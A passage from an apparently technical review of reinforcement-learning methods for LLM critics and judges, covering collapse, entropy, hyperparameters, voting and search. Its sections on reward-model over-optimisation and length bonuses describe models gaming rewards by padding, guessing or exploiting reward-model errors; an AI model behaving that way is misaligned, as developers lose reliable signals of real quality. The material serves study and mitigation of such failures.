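Dong and colleagues attribute the collapse to guessing, which earned as much reward as reasoning with far fewer tokens. This can't fully explain it, because the reward didn't penalise length. GRPO does average over the tokens in each output, so it reinforces each token more strongly in a short correct answer than in a long one. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this averaging, did little better, at 0.758. The collapse also wasn't universal. Qwen2.5 improved on one of the four tasks, and a Mistral model of the same size improved on all of them.

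The researchers tried three ways of rewarding length. The table gives their results on the sensitivity task:

| Reward | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 |
| Verdict only | 0.749 | 170 |
| Bonus for every extra token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | 990 |
| Bonus for length up to the target, only if the verdict is correct | 0.851 | 980 |

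With the unlimited bonus, the judge filled the available space with repetitive nonsense. With the penalty, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The last version worked much better at almost the same length, and it also did best on the other task tested. But it still rewards padding whenever the verdict is correct, and JudgeLRM got worse with a length bonus, so other developers may not see the same gain.

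Shorter reasoning doesn't always mean that training has failed, since R1-Reward's outputs became about 15% shorter while its accuracy rose. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) therefore counts a model that solves maths problems as collapsed only if its average output length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. A judge needs its own threshold, since Dong and colleagues' judge wrote only 300 tokens to begin with.

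### Loss of variety

Training can narrow a model's outputs until it writes almost the same thing every time. Researchers track this with entropy, which for one token is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06.

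The evidence on entropy comes mainly from models that solve problems rather than models that judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a tradeoff in which early gains in accuracy use up entropy and later progress stops. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy: the clipping threshold, how many updates rely on old samples, and how varied the training data are. Its experiments link severe loss of entropy to poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. They also show that performance can improve without any loss of entropy.

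Low entropy in a judge produces groups with identical rewards, because a judge that always writes the same assessment always gives the same verdict. Voting over several assessments also stops helping. This provides an easy test, since a judge that still gains from voting has kept some useful variety. After training, R1-Reward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.9% to 76.5% with fifteen votes. The larger version of MR. Judge rose from 75.5% to 79.5% with ten.

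### Over-optimising a learned reward model

A critic such as CriticGPT gets its reward from a model of human ratings, and that model makes mistakes. Write the predicted rating of a critique as

$$\hat{r} = q + e$$

where $q$ is its real quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. Training favours critiques with a high $\hat{r}$, and some of them score well only because $e$ is high.

Errors in the reward model don't by themselves make critiques worse. Suppose a critique's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A critique that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1.6 points better than average. The reward model overestimates its quality, but higher-scoring critiques are still better on average. Quality starts to fall when the errors grow as the critic moves away from the critiques that people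 rated. For example, if raters slightly preferred longer critiques, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to critiques far longer than any they saw. The predicted reward then rises while human ratings fall.

Direct evidence for this pattern comes from training assistants, and Ouyang and colleagues cited the pattern as their reason for InstructGPT's KL penalty. The evidence for critics and judges is indirect. RM-NLHF's reward predictor lost accuracy when its developers stopped updating it. Dong and colleagues' unlimited length bonus shows how far reward can diverge from quality, although that reward came from a formula. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping EnGRICH's checker fixed doesn't rule out reward hacking.

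Developers can't detect this failure from the training reward, because the reward itself has gone wrong, so people have to rate critiques from several points in the run. If raters compare 200 pairs of critiques, each with one from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint, the preference rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a clear decline, but not a slight one. Between these checks, developers can use a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as the share of known bugs that the critic catches. A second reward model trained on other raters' judgements is also useful, but it may overrate long critiques as the first one does.

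If ratings have fallen, the simplest fix is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A stronger KL penalty can also help, but it limits how much the critic can improve. New human ratings of the critic's current outputs address the cause, because they correct the reward model where it has begun to fail.

A judge that learns from a fixed rule has no reward model to exploit, but it can still memorise its training pairs. When it does, its training reward rises while its agreement with people on new pairs stays flat or falls. None of the measurements below can show whether another model can exploit the finished judge.

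### What to monitor

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio and loss on any token | Sudden spikes | Numerical collapse |
| Largest advantage | Growth as the batch approaches 100% correct | A few mistakes or wrong labels dominate the update |
| Share of groups that are entirely right | Steady rise | Little left to learn from these pairs, or loss of variety |
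| Share of groups that are entirely wrong | The same pairs stay wrong | Wrong labels, or pairs that are too difficult |
| Rater disagreement on pairs that pass the filter | Higher than in the full dataset | Filtering has concentrated disputed pairs |
| Share of outputs in the correct format | Decline while accuracy rises | Repetition or broken structure |
| Share of outputs that reach the length limit | Rise | Runaway reasoning that looks like poor judgement |
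| Average length, together with accuracy on new pairs | Both fall | Guessing in place of reasoning |
| Entropy and the gain from voting | Both approach zero | Loss of variety |
| Verdict that the reasoning supports, with the real verdict hidden | Frequent disagreement with the real verdict | Reasoning that doesn't lead to the verdict |
| Training reward and agreement with people on new pairs | The gap widens | Memorised training pairs |
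| Learned reward and new human ratings | Reward rises while ratings stay flat or fall | Over-optimisation of the reward model |

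## Choosing the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, unlike the weights, which the model learns. Some of the failures described above depend on these settings. Published values are a sensible place to start, but few come from careful comparisons.

### Published settings

The table covers five judges from earlier sections and two new ones. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to compare answers to questions about images. The model is a judge, despite the word "critic" in its name. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter judge that assesses the individual steps of tool-using agents.

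| Judge | KL coefficient β | Learning rate | Assessments per input | Output limit (tokens) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | – | 1 if correct, −1 if not |
| J1, 8B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 4,096 | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| J1, 70B | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, later 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 4,096 | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| R1-Reward, 7B | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 0 to 2, for verdict, consistency and format |
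| RM-R1, 7B to 32B | – | – | – | 512 to 8,192 compared | 1 if correct, −1 if not |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1, 7B | – | – | – | – | 0.9 for verdict, 0.1 for format |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | – | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 12,000 | Verdict times quality of reasons |
| *ToolPRMBench*, 4B | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 4,096 | 1 if correct, 0 if not |

Chen and colleagues list RM-R1's remaining settings in an appendix, and the code for both RM-R1 and LLaVA-Critic-R1 is public.

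Batch sizes are harder to compare because they can be measured in inputs or assessments. DeepSeek-GRM trained for 900 steps with a batch size of 512. If that means 512 questions, training covered its 237,000 questions about twice. If it means 512 assessments, at four per question, training covered only about half of the questions.

### The KL coefficient

The ideal solution of the penalised problem multiplies each text's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, so a smaller β lets the judge move further from its starting point. When the reward depends only on the verdict, this gives a simple formula for the probability $p$ of a correct verdict:

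$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}})/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Take a verdict that starts at 50%, with rewards of 1 and −1. If β is 1, the odds rise from 1 to $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the judge ends up correct 88% of the time. If β is 0.5, the odds rise to $e^4 \approx 55$ and the judge is correct 98% of the time.

The published coefficients are much smaller. With DeepSeek-GRM's 0.08, even a correct verdict that started at 1% would end above 99.99%, so in theory the penalty hardly restrains the verdict. The penalty does preserve everything the reward ignores, because two assessments with the same reward keep their relative starting probabilities. If the judge was originally 99 times as likely to write its criteria first as to skip them, the ideal solution keeps that ratio among its correct assessments. Without a penalty, the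 ratio could drift during training.

This helps explain why Liu and colleagues used a larger KL penalty instead of a format reward. Fine-tuning had already taught DeepSeek-GRM to write principles, critiques and scores in order, so keeping it close to the starting model helped preserve that format. A format reward covers only what a rule can check, such as whether the scores are readable. The KL penalty also discourages drift in the principles and critiques, and the researchers wanted it to prevent severe biases.

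They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards other kinds of task. Since 0.08 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better. They also seem to have looked at the test benchmarks while choosing the coefficient, which would make the final scores slightly too high.

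Whitehouse and colleagues tried penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 for the 8-billion-parameter J1, and 0.01 gave the best accuracy on their development set. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they set the coefficient to 0 to encourage exploration.

A penalty coefficient that works in one GRPO implementation may not work in another because, as Lambert notes, implementations differ in how they apply the penalty. If the software subtracts the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalises the rewards, the rewards in a group of entirely correct verdicts differ only because of the penalties. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages as large as those in a group with both correct and incorrect verdicts. Adding the penalty to the loss instead avoids this.

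### Learning rate and clipping range

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The published rates for reinforcement learning are lower than those for the supervised stage before it: 12.5 times lower for DeepSeek-GRM, ten times for R1-Reward and five times for the judge in *ToolPRMBench*. A lower rate makes sense because a gradient estimated from a few samples is noisy, and a bad step also affects the assessments the judge writes next.

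Larger models mostly use lower learning rates, but the 14- and 30-billion-parameter judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used the same rate as the 4-billion-parameter one. The DeepSeek-GRM and J1 papers describe sweeps of the KL coefficient but not of the learning rate, so their learning rates are known to work but may not be the best.

The clipping range $\varepsilon$ has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every probability ratio is 1. Developers who make only one update per batch can therefore ignore it.

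Zhang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses 0.0002, with two updates per batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability starts at 10% can rise to 12% before clipping stops the increase, but with 0.0002 it can rise only to 10.002%. Such a narrow range would suit a ratio averaged over the whole text, where changes in individual tokens largely cancel, but the paper describes the algorithm as GRPO, which normally calculates a separate ratio for each token. Anyone copying this value should first check how their software calculates the ratio. A narrower range doesn't prevent the numerical collapse that StableReinforce addresses.

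### Group size and sampling temperature

Larger groups give GRPO a more accurate baseline and make it less likely that all the rewards in a group are identical, but they require more compute per input. Liu and colleagues chose four assessments per question to balance efficiency and performance.

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 512 assessments per step, and the judge is right 70% of the time on every pair. With groups of four, the batch covers 128 pairs, and about 96 of them have mixed rewards. With groups of eight, it covers 64 pairs, and about 60 have mixed rewards. The smaller groups produce more pairs with mixed rewards, but waste 25% of the assessments instead of 6%. At 90% accuracy, the waste rises to 66% with groups of four and 43% with groups of eight, so larger groups become more attractive as the judge improves.

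Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the model samples each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its ordinary probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. A low temperature therefore produces less varied assessments and more groups with identical rewards. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the simplest choice mathematically, because the policy gradient is derived for samples drawn from the model's own probabilities.

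The temperature used in testing can change the apparent benefit of training. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled a single assessment at a temperature of 0.5, average accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 67.9%. Comparisons between training settings need the same test temperature, preferably the one the finished judge will use.

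### Reward weights

When a reward has several parts, the weights should reflect which mistakes matter most. LLaVA-Critic-R1's reward is

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where each part is 1 or 0. A correct verdict in the wrong format earns 0.9, and a wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.1, so the judge can't make up for bad verdicts with good formatting.

Under GRPO, however, a reward with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct but one assessment has the wrong format. Seven assessments get a reward of 1 and one gets 0.9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the badly formatted assessment has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong verdict would have. In a group with both right and wrong verdicts, the same formatting mistake lowers the advantage much less. The format reward therefore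 matters more as the judge becomes more accurate. If this causes problems, a developer can subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version with all the weight on format. On average across two benchmarks of image-related judgements, the starting model scored 62.0%, the format-only version 62.6% and the full version 68.1%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from learning to give correct verdicts. This comparison can't show whether 0.9 is a better weight than, say, 0.8.

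A format reward may be unnecessary if the starting model already follows the format. Chen and colleagues found that the reward made no significant difference to RM-R1, which had already learned the format by imitation.

### Length limit and stopping point

The length limit should be high enough that the judge rarely reaches it. J1's limit was 4,096 tokens, but responses from most of its pairwise versions settled at around 500 tokens, and those from its single-score version at 300 to 400. A higher limit would probably have changed little. RM-R1's accuracy improved as its limit rose to 8,192, but the model in that test had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1.

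Training can go on too long. LLaVA-Critic-R1's accuracy as a judge rose for about 200 steps and then fluctuated. Its own ability to answer questions peaked around step 350 and then declined, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. A developer who needed only a judge could have stopped well before the end of the run.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also biases the reported accuracy upward, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1's checkpoints by their accuracy on RewardBench, then reported RewardBench among the results. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints on 350 pairs of responses, and any two checkpoints disagree on 30% of the pairs. The best would then appear about three points better than the average. Neighbouring checkpoints usually agree more than this, which reduces the bias,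 but the final test should still use pairs that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

### How much of a difference is noise

Whitehouse and colleagues compared several settings for the 8-billion-parameter J1. The column headings give the approximate number of comparisons in each benchmark. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, which tests whether a judge can check detailed instructions, count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders.

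| Version | PPE Preference (10,200) | PPE Correctness (12,700) | RewardBench (3,000) | RM-Bench (4,000) | JudgeBench (350) | FollowBenchEval (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Format reward | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Prompt that asks for a plan first | 59.1 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
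| No KL penalty | 59.8 | 59.4 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Bonus for entropy | 59.3 | 58.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

Penalising wrong verdicts lowers accuracy on FollowBenchEval from 48.3% to 42.0%, but that is a loss of only 13 pairs, and the gain on JudgeBench is 10 pairs. When two judges take the same test and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 0.3$, a difference has to reach about 7.5 points on FollowBenchEval or 5.7 on JudgeBench to stand out from chance at the usual 5% level, and none of the changes in the table is that large.

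On RM-Bench the threshold is about 1.7 points if the comparisons are independent, so the drop from 73.4% to 70.8% is too large to be explained by the size of the test. But it is hard to see how the penalty could have caused the drop, because GRPO gives rewards of 1 and −1 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Even without the division by the standard deviation, the change would only double every advantage. Unless badly formatted outputs received a third value, Whitehouse and colleagues in effect trained both judges the same way.

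If so, the 2.6-point difference on RM-Bench is a rough measure of how much results vary between runs with the same settings. The order of the data, the sampled assessments and small numerical differences can all change how training proceeds. Testing on more pairs doesn't remove this variation. Removing the KL penalty lowered the RM-Bench score by 3.6 points, only slightly more than the difference between those runs, and barely changed the other scores, so the evidence that J1 needed a penalty is weak.

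The default run's RM-Bench score may also have been high by chance. All five alternatives in the table scored lower, as did the two versions of J1 that wrote scores. The entropy bonus has the most convincing effect, because it lowered all six results and the judge's outputs became longer and more repetitive.

Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating each run with different random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. The comparisons of settings for J1, DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic-R1 give one figure per version, with no range over repeated runs. Differences of one or two points between their versions are therefore weak evidence, even on large benchmarks. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two versions still has a standard error of 1.6 points after three runs of each.

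Repeating a small run needn't take much compute. R1-Reward's reinforcement learning took 12 hours on four H800 GPUs, so three runs would take 144 GPU-hours. Three runs for DeepSeek-GRM would take about 6,000 GPU-hours.

### An order for tuning

This order is based on how the settings interact, not on an experiment that compared different orders.

1. Set aside about 3,000 human-labelled pairs for comparing settings and a separate set for the final test. With 3,000 pairs, a developer can detect differences of about two points between two finished judges.
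2. Choose a length limit that very few outputs reach. Add a format reward only if the starting model often gets the format wrong.
3. Run a plain recipe three times with different seeds. A reasonable one has rewards of 1 and 0, β = 0.01, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, eight assessments per input and a temperature of 1. The spread of the results shows how large a difference has to be before it is worth acting on.
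4. Tune the learning rate first, because it affects how far the judge moves under every other setting. Try about a third of the starting value and three times as much.
5. Tune β next, for example with 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Check the accuracy on each kind of task separately, since an average can hide a collapse like DeepSeek-GRM's on chat.
6. Increase the group size if many groups have identical rewards and the judge still makes mistakes.
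7. Adjust the reward weights only to correct a specific fault, such as verdicts that contradict the reasoning.
8. Leave the clipping range and temperature alone unless the probability ratios spike or the assessments lose their variety.
9. Repeat the best recipe with new seeds, choose each run's checkpoint on the first set of pairs, and use the final test set once.

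## Using search in place of training or on top of it

Developers can also improve a critic or judge without changing its weights. A critic can write many critiques of the same answer, and a reward model can pick the best. A judge can assess the same answers several times and combine its scores. These methods use extra compute for every critique or judgement, whereas training takes a lot of compute once.

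Search can replace only the reinforcement learning that follows reward model training. It still requires human ratings to train the reward model that picks the best critique.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Force Sampling Beam Search, which McAleese and colleagues combined with the trained critic, uses the quote-and-comment format of CriticGPT's critiques to make the critic keep looking for problems:

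1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the resulting critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end of each, add the marker again and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two of these eight, and continue in the same way until the fourth round is complete.

The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, which makes 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. All 28 then compete, including the short ones from the first round. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

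$$r + b\,h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted problems and $b$ is a bonus for each of them.

Suppose one critique scores 1.2 and quotes two problems, and another scores 0.9 and quotes four. With no bonus per quoted problem, the first ranks higher. The second quotes two more problems and scores 0.3 lower, so it ranks higher once the bonus exceeds 0.15 per problem.

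The bonus controls how cautious the critic is. With a small bonus, the search picks short critiques that the reward model rates highly. With a larger one, it picks critiques that list more possible bugs, even if they score somewhat lower, which increases the risk of false claims. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted problems per critique, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results.

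Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious, and adding the search countered this by making its critiques more comprehensive. A developer can also change the search's bonus at any time, whereas making the critic less cautious would require another training run.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for people who rate code. To find out, they would have to collect ratings with each setting, train a separate assistant on each set of ratings and compare the assistants. They considered this too expensive.

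### The same search without critique training

To see whether search could replace the critic's reinforcement learning, the researchers also ran the search with ChatGPT, using the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but they always contained more false claims and nitpicks than those of the trained critic with search.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers set the bonuses according to the lengths of the critiques each model produced during the search. ChatGPT's critiques therefore averaged four to seven quoted problems, while the trained critic's averaged two to five. The researchers didn't test very short critiques from ChatGPT, which might have contained fewer false claims. Still, the result suggests that 28 samples and a good reward model can't fully replace training.

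One likely reason is that search can only choose from what the model already writes. If ChatGPT would write a certain kind of critique once in a thousand attempts, 28 independent samples would include one only about 3% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make that kind of critique common. (Force Sampling Beam Search does somewhat better than independent sampling, because it builds on the most promising critiques.)

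Like training, search exploits the reward model's mistakes. Using one reward model for both could make this worse, because the trained critic may already favour text that the reward model overrates. Contractors still rated CriticGPT's final critiques as more comprehensive, so any such effect did not cancel the benefit.

### Voting over several assessments

A judge can vote without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues simply add up the scores that DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer in several assessments:

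$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in assessment $j$, and $k$ is the number of assessments. They shuffle the answers before each one, so that a preference for the first position tends to cancel out.

Suppose three assessments give answer A scores of 7, 7 and 9, and answer B scores of 8, 8 and 5. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A has the higher total, 23 to 21. Adding the scores takes into account the size of each preference, which a majority vote ignores.

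The table gives DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy on four benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The last column adds a second model that filters the assessments:

| Assessments per question | Before RL | After RL | After RL, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, always taking the most likely token | 68.8 | 69.9 | – |
| One, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 | 67.8 | 67.9 | – |
| Eight, sampled | 69.3 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
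| Thirty-two, sampled | – | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues measure the benefit of voting against the 67.9 scored by a single sampled assessment, so eight votes appear to add 2.7 points. But a single assessment doesn't have to be sampled, and always taking the most likely token scores 69.9. Against that baseline, eight votes add 0.7 points and 32 votes add 1.1.

The table also shows that reinforcement learning was at least as good as voting over eight samples. The judge scored 69.3 with eight votes before reinforcement learning and 69.9 with a single assessment afterwards, when each judgement took an eighth as much computation. The difference is small and comes from one training run. The two methods also worked well together, as voting over eight samples added 1.5 points to the sampled score before reinforcement learning and 2.7 points after it.

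Voting helps only on questions where the judge is right more often than not. A majority of nine independent assessments is correct 73% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being correct, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. On PPE Correctness, 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.4%. Accuracy on the benchmark's programming questions stayed at about 50%, since voting adds little when the judge can't work out the solution.

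### Filtering the votes

Some assessments are careless, and giving them equal weight makes voting less effective. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether an assessment's verdict is correct. They trained it on assessments with known labels, some written by DeepSeek-GRM itself. In use, it scores all the assessments, and only the top-scoring half count toward the vote.

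With this filter, eight assessments scored 72.0, one point higher than 32 assessments without it. If a developer can train a filter, doing so seems more worthwhile than adding assessments.

The number of assessments that pass the filter also matters. Keeping 16 of 32 gave a score of 72.8, keeping eight gave 72.7, and keeping only the best one gave 71.5. Keeping one gave the best result on PPE Correctness (65.2%, versus 63.2% for 16) but did much worse on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (65.2% versus 70.3%). An ordinary scalar reward model built on the same base model showed a similar pattern, with 66.7% on PPE Correctness and 57.9% on RMB. The filter is also a scalar model, and its strengths and weaknesses probably affect the result more when it keeps only one assessment.

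On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5% by voting over 32 assessments, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one assessment (88.4%). Liu and colleagues conclude that extra sampling can be more effective than a larger model. However, the larger version was not trained with reinforcement learning. It also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 assessments by the smaller model take roughly 23 times as much arithmetic if all the assessments are equally long. The smaller model does need far less memory.

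### Repeated sampling with J1

Whitehouse and colleagues tested 32 samples with both kinds of J1 judge. The pairwise judge took a majority vote and the single-score judge averaged its scores. The table gives their overall accuracy on PPE, which averages human preferences and correctness:

| Judge | One assessment | 32 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| Pairwise, 70B | 69.6 | 70.4 |
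| Single score, 8B | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| Single score, 70B | 57.8 | 70.0 |

The pairwise judges gained at most 1.5 points from sampling, much less than they had already gained from reinforcement learning, which raised the smaller judge by 4.3 points and the larger one by 3.8.

Much of the single-score judges' apparently far larger gain comes from breaking ties, which these figures count as wrong. On PPE Correctness, averaging 32 scores raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. With a single score, the judge tied on 13.7% of the pairs, so breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 71.9%. The remaining gain of about three points comes from better judgement. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the same calculation leaves about two points.

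### Why scalar models gain nothing from resampling

A scalar reward model doesn't sample anything, so it gives the same answer the same score every time. Averaging 32 identical scores changes nothing.

Having a reward model write a critique before scoring doesn't necessarily make repeated sampling useful. Liu and colleagues tested a version of CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique and then calculates a score from it with a separate output layer. Taking eight samples improved its overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. The critiques differed a good deal but the scores hardly changed, and sampling helps only when differences between assessments change the final score.

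A developer can average the scores of several scalar models. If the models were trained on different data or from different starting points, their errors will partly cancel, but the developer has to train and run all of them.

### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

Using the same number of samples for every question wastes computation on easy ones. E-GRM, a method by Xue and colleagues, reserves long reasoning for uncertain cases. It samples five quick answers, and if fewer than four agree, it generates several longer pieces of reasoning and a small scoring model picks the best.

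The scoring model learns from reference quality scores, which can come from people or a stronger model. Its loss penalises both inaccurate scores and pairs of texts in the wrong order. In tests of a 14-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the researchers removed each part in turn:

| Version | Accuracy | Computing (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
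| Long reasoning on every question | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning saved about a third of the computing and time. The paper's text gives savings of 49% and 62%, but its table doesn't support these figures. Computing rises by 49% when every question gets long reasoning, which is equivalent to a saving of about a third when unnecessary reasoning is skipped. The paper also reports the same accuracy, 78.4%, for a smaller model on MATH and for E-GRM on a separate set of 500 problems, so the accuracy figures need independent confirmation.

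The agreement test is also less reliable for pairwise verdicts than for maths answers. Five guesses at a maths problem will rarely agree, because wrong answers can differ in many ways, but a verdict has only two possible values. A judge that picks at random will give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases, and E-GRM would then skip the reasoning when the judge needs it. Requiring all five verdicts to agree would reduce this to about 6%, but more easy pairs would then get long reasoning too. Neither rule catches a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

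### Search that creates training data

Developers can also use search before training and then run the trained judge only once per question. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes this use from search that improves individual answers without changing the model.

Many of these methods use Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes a solution one step at a time, and the search can branch from any partial solution. The search completes the solution from different points and records how often the result is correct. If three of four attempts from one point succeed, that point's estimated value is 0.75. The search puts more effort into promising branches while still exploring others.

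These values can become labels for a reward model. *AgentRM* (2025) uses a similar search on tasks such as online shopping, where the only reward comes at the end. Its reward model learns to predict the value of each intermediate state, so nobody has to rate the steps by hand.

Tree search can also produce pairs of answers for a judge to compare. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) used tree search to write short and long solutions to questions about images, some correct and some wrong. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones in every combination of lengths, which discourages the judge from using length as a shortcut. They added 13,000 such pairs to 142,000 existing ones for supervised training, or mixed them with 16,000 existing pairs for reinforcement learning. They report consistent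 improvements, but the labels record only whether the final answer is correct, so the new pairs contain no information about human taste.

Search can generate varied answers for training a reward model while another source provides the labels. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025), tree search generates answers to factual questions and GPT-4 scores them from 1 to 5. The researchers remove near-duplicates and balance the number of answers at each score. They then train a reward model on these scored answers and use it to guide further searches. Any bias in GPT-4's scores therefore affects both the reward model and the answers that later searches favour.

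#### A tree of criteria

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, applied the idea to the judge's own reasoning. For each labelled pair of answers, their method, SyncPL, generates ten criteria, two scoring guides for each criterion and two judgements for each guide. This makes 40 judgements per pair, although the researchers used shortcuts to reduce the work.

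Two rules turn the tree into training data. Criteria that produce a larger gap between the two answers' scores move to the front of the list, on the assumption that they matter more. Judgements that disagree with most others on the same criterion count as bad examples. The judge first imitates the good examples, then learns from pairs of good and bad ones through DPO, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the sense used here.

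The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 79.3% on RewardBench before this training, 82.1% after imitation and 83.1% after DPO. A version trained to consider several criteria in one long assessment reached 84.2%. Before DPO, the judge became more accurate as it combined separate judgements on more criteria, but afterwards it could do well with just one criterion, so training had replaced some of the search.

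The long version gained less on two other benchmarks, 1.3 points on Auto-J and 0.3 on MT-Bench. Copying a larger model's reasoning had helped more than the search did, raising the original model's score on RewardBench from 65.7% to 79.3% before SyncPL began.

### Training once or paying for every judgement

Whether extra samples are worthwhile depends mainly on how often the model will be used. Let $T$ be the cost of training, $c$ the cost of one assessment and $k$ the number of samples that would give similar accuracy without the training. Training becomes cheaper after

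$$N = \frac{T}{(k-1)\,c}$$

judgements.

DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning took about 2,000 GPU-hours and helped at least as much as voting over eight sampled assessments. If one assessment takes two GPU-seconds, the seven extra samples add 14 GPU-seconds to each judgement, so training uses less GPU time than voting after about 510,000 judgements. A policy-training run with 1,000 steps and 512 outputs per step needs about that many. If the developer needs ten reward-model training runs to find good settings, the break-even point rises to about 5.1 million judgements.

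Voting over eight samples is unattractive for training policies because calculating rewards would take eight times as much compute throughout the run, and even a single written assessment takes far more compute than a scalar score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the use of generative reward models in large training runs. They point out that generating eight samples in parallel need not take much longer than generating one, but parallel samples still occupy GPUs that could be used for other work.

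Search makes more sense when a person will read the result. Human critics in the CriticGPT study spent a median of 50 minutes on each answer, so generating 28 critiques probably costs little compared with paying them for that time. The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost, because the four rounds of Force Sampling Beam Search must run one after another. The reward model can also help choose which answers people should check. When McAleese and colleagues gave priority to answers whose critiques scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

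## Choosing between reinforcement learning and supervised training

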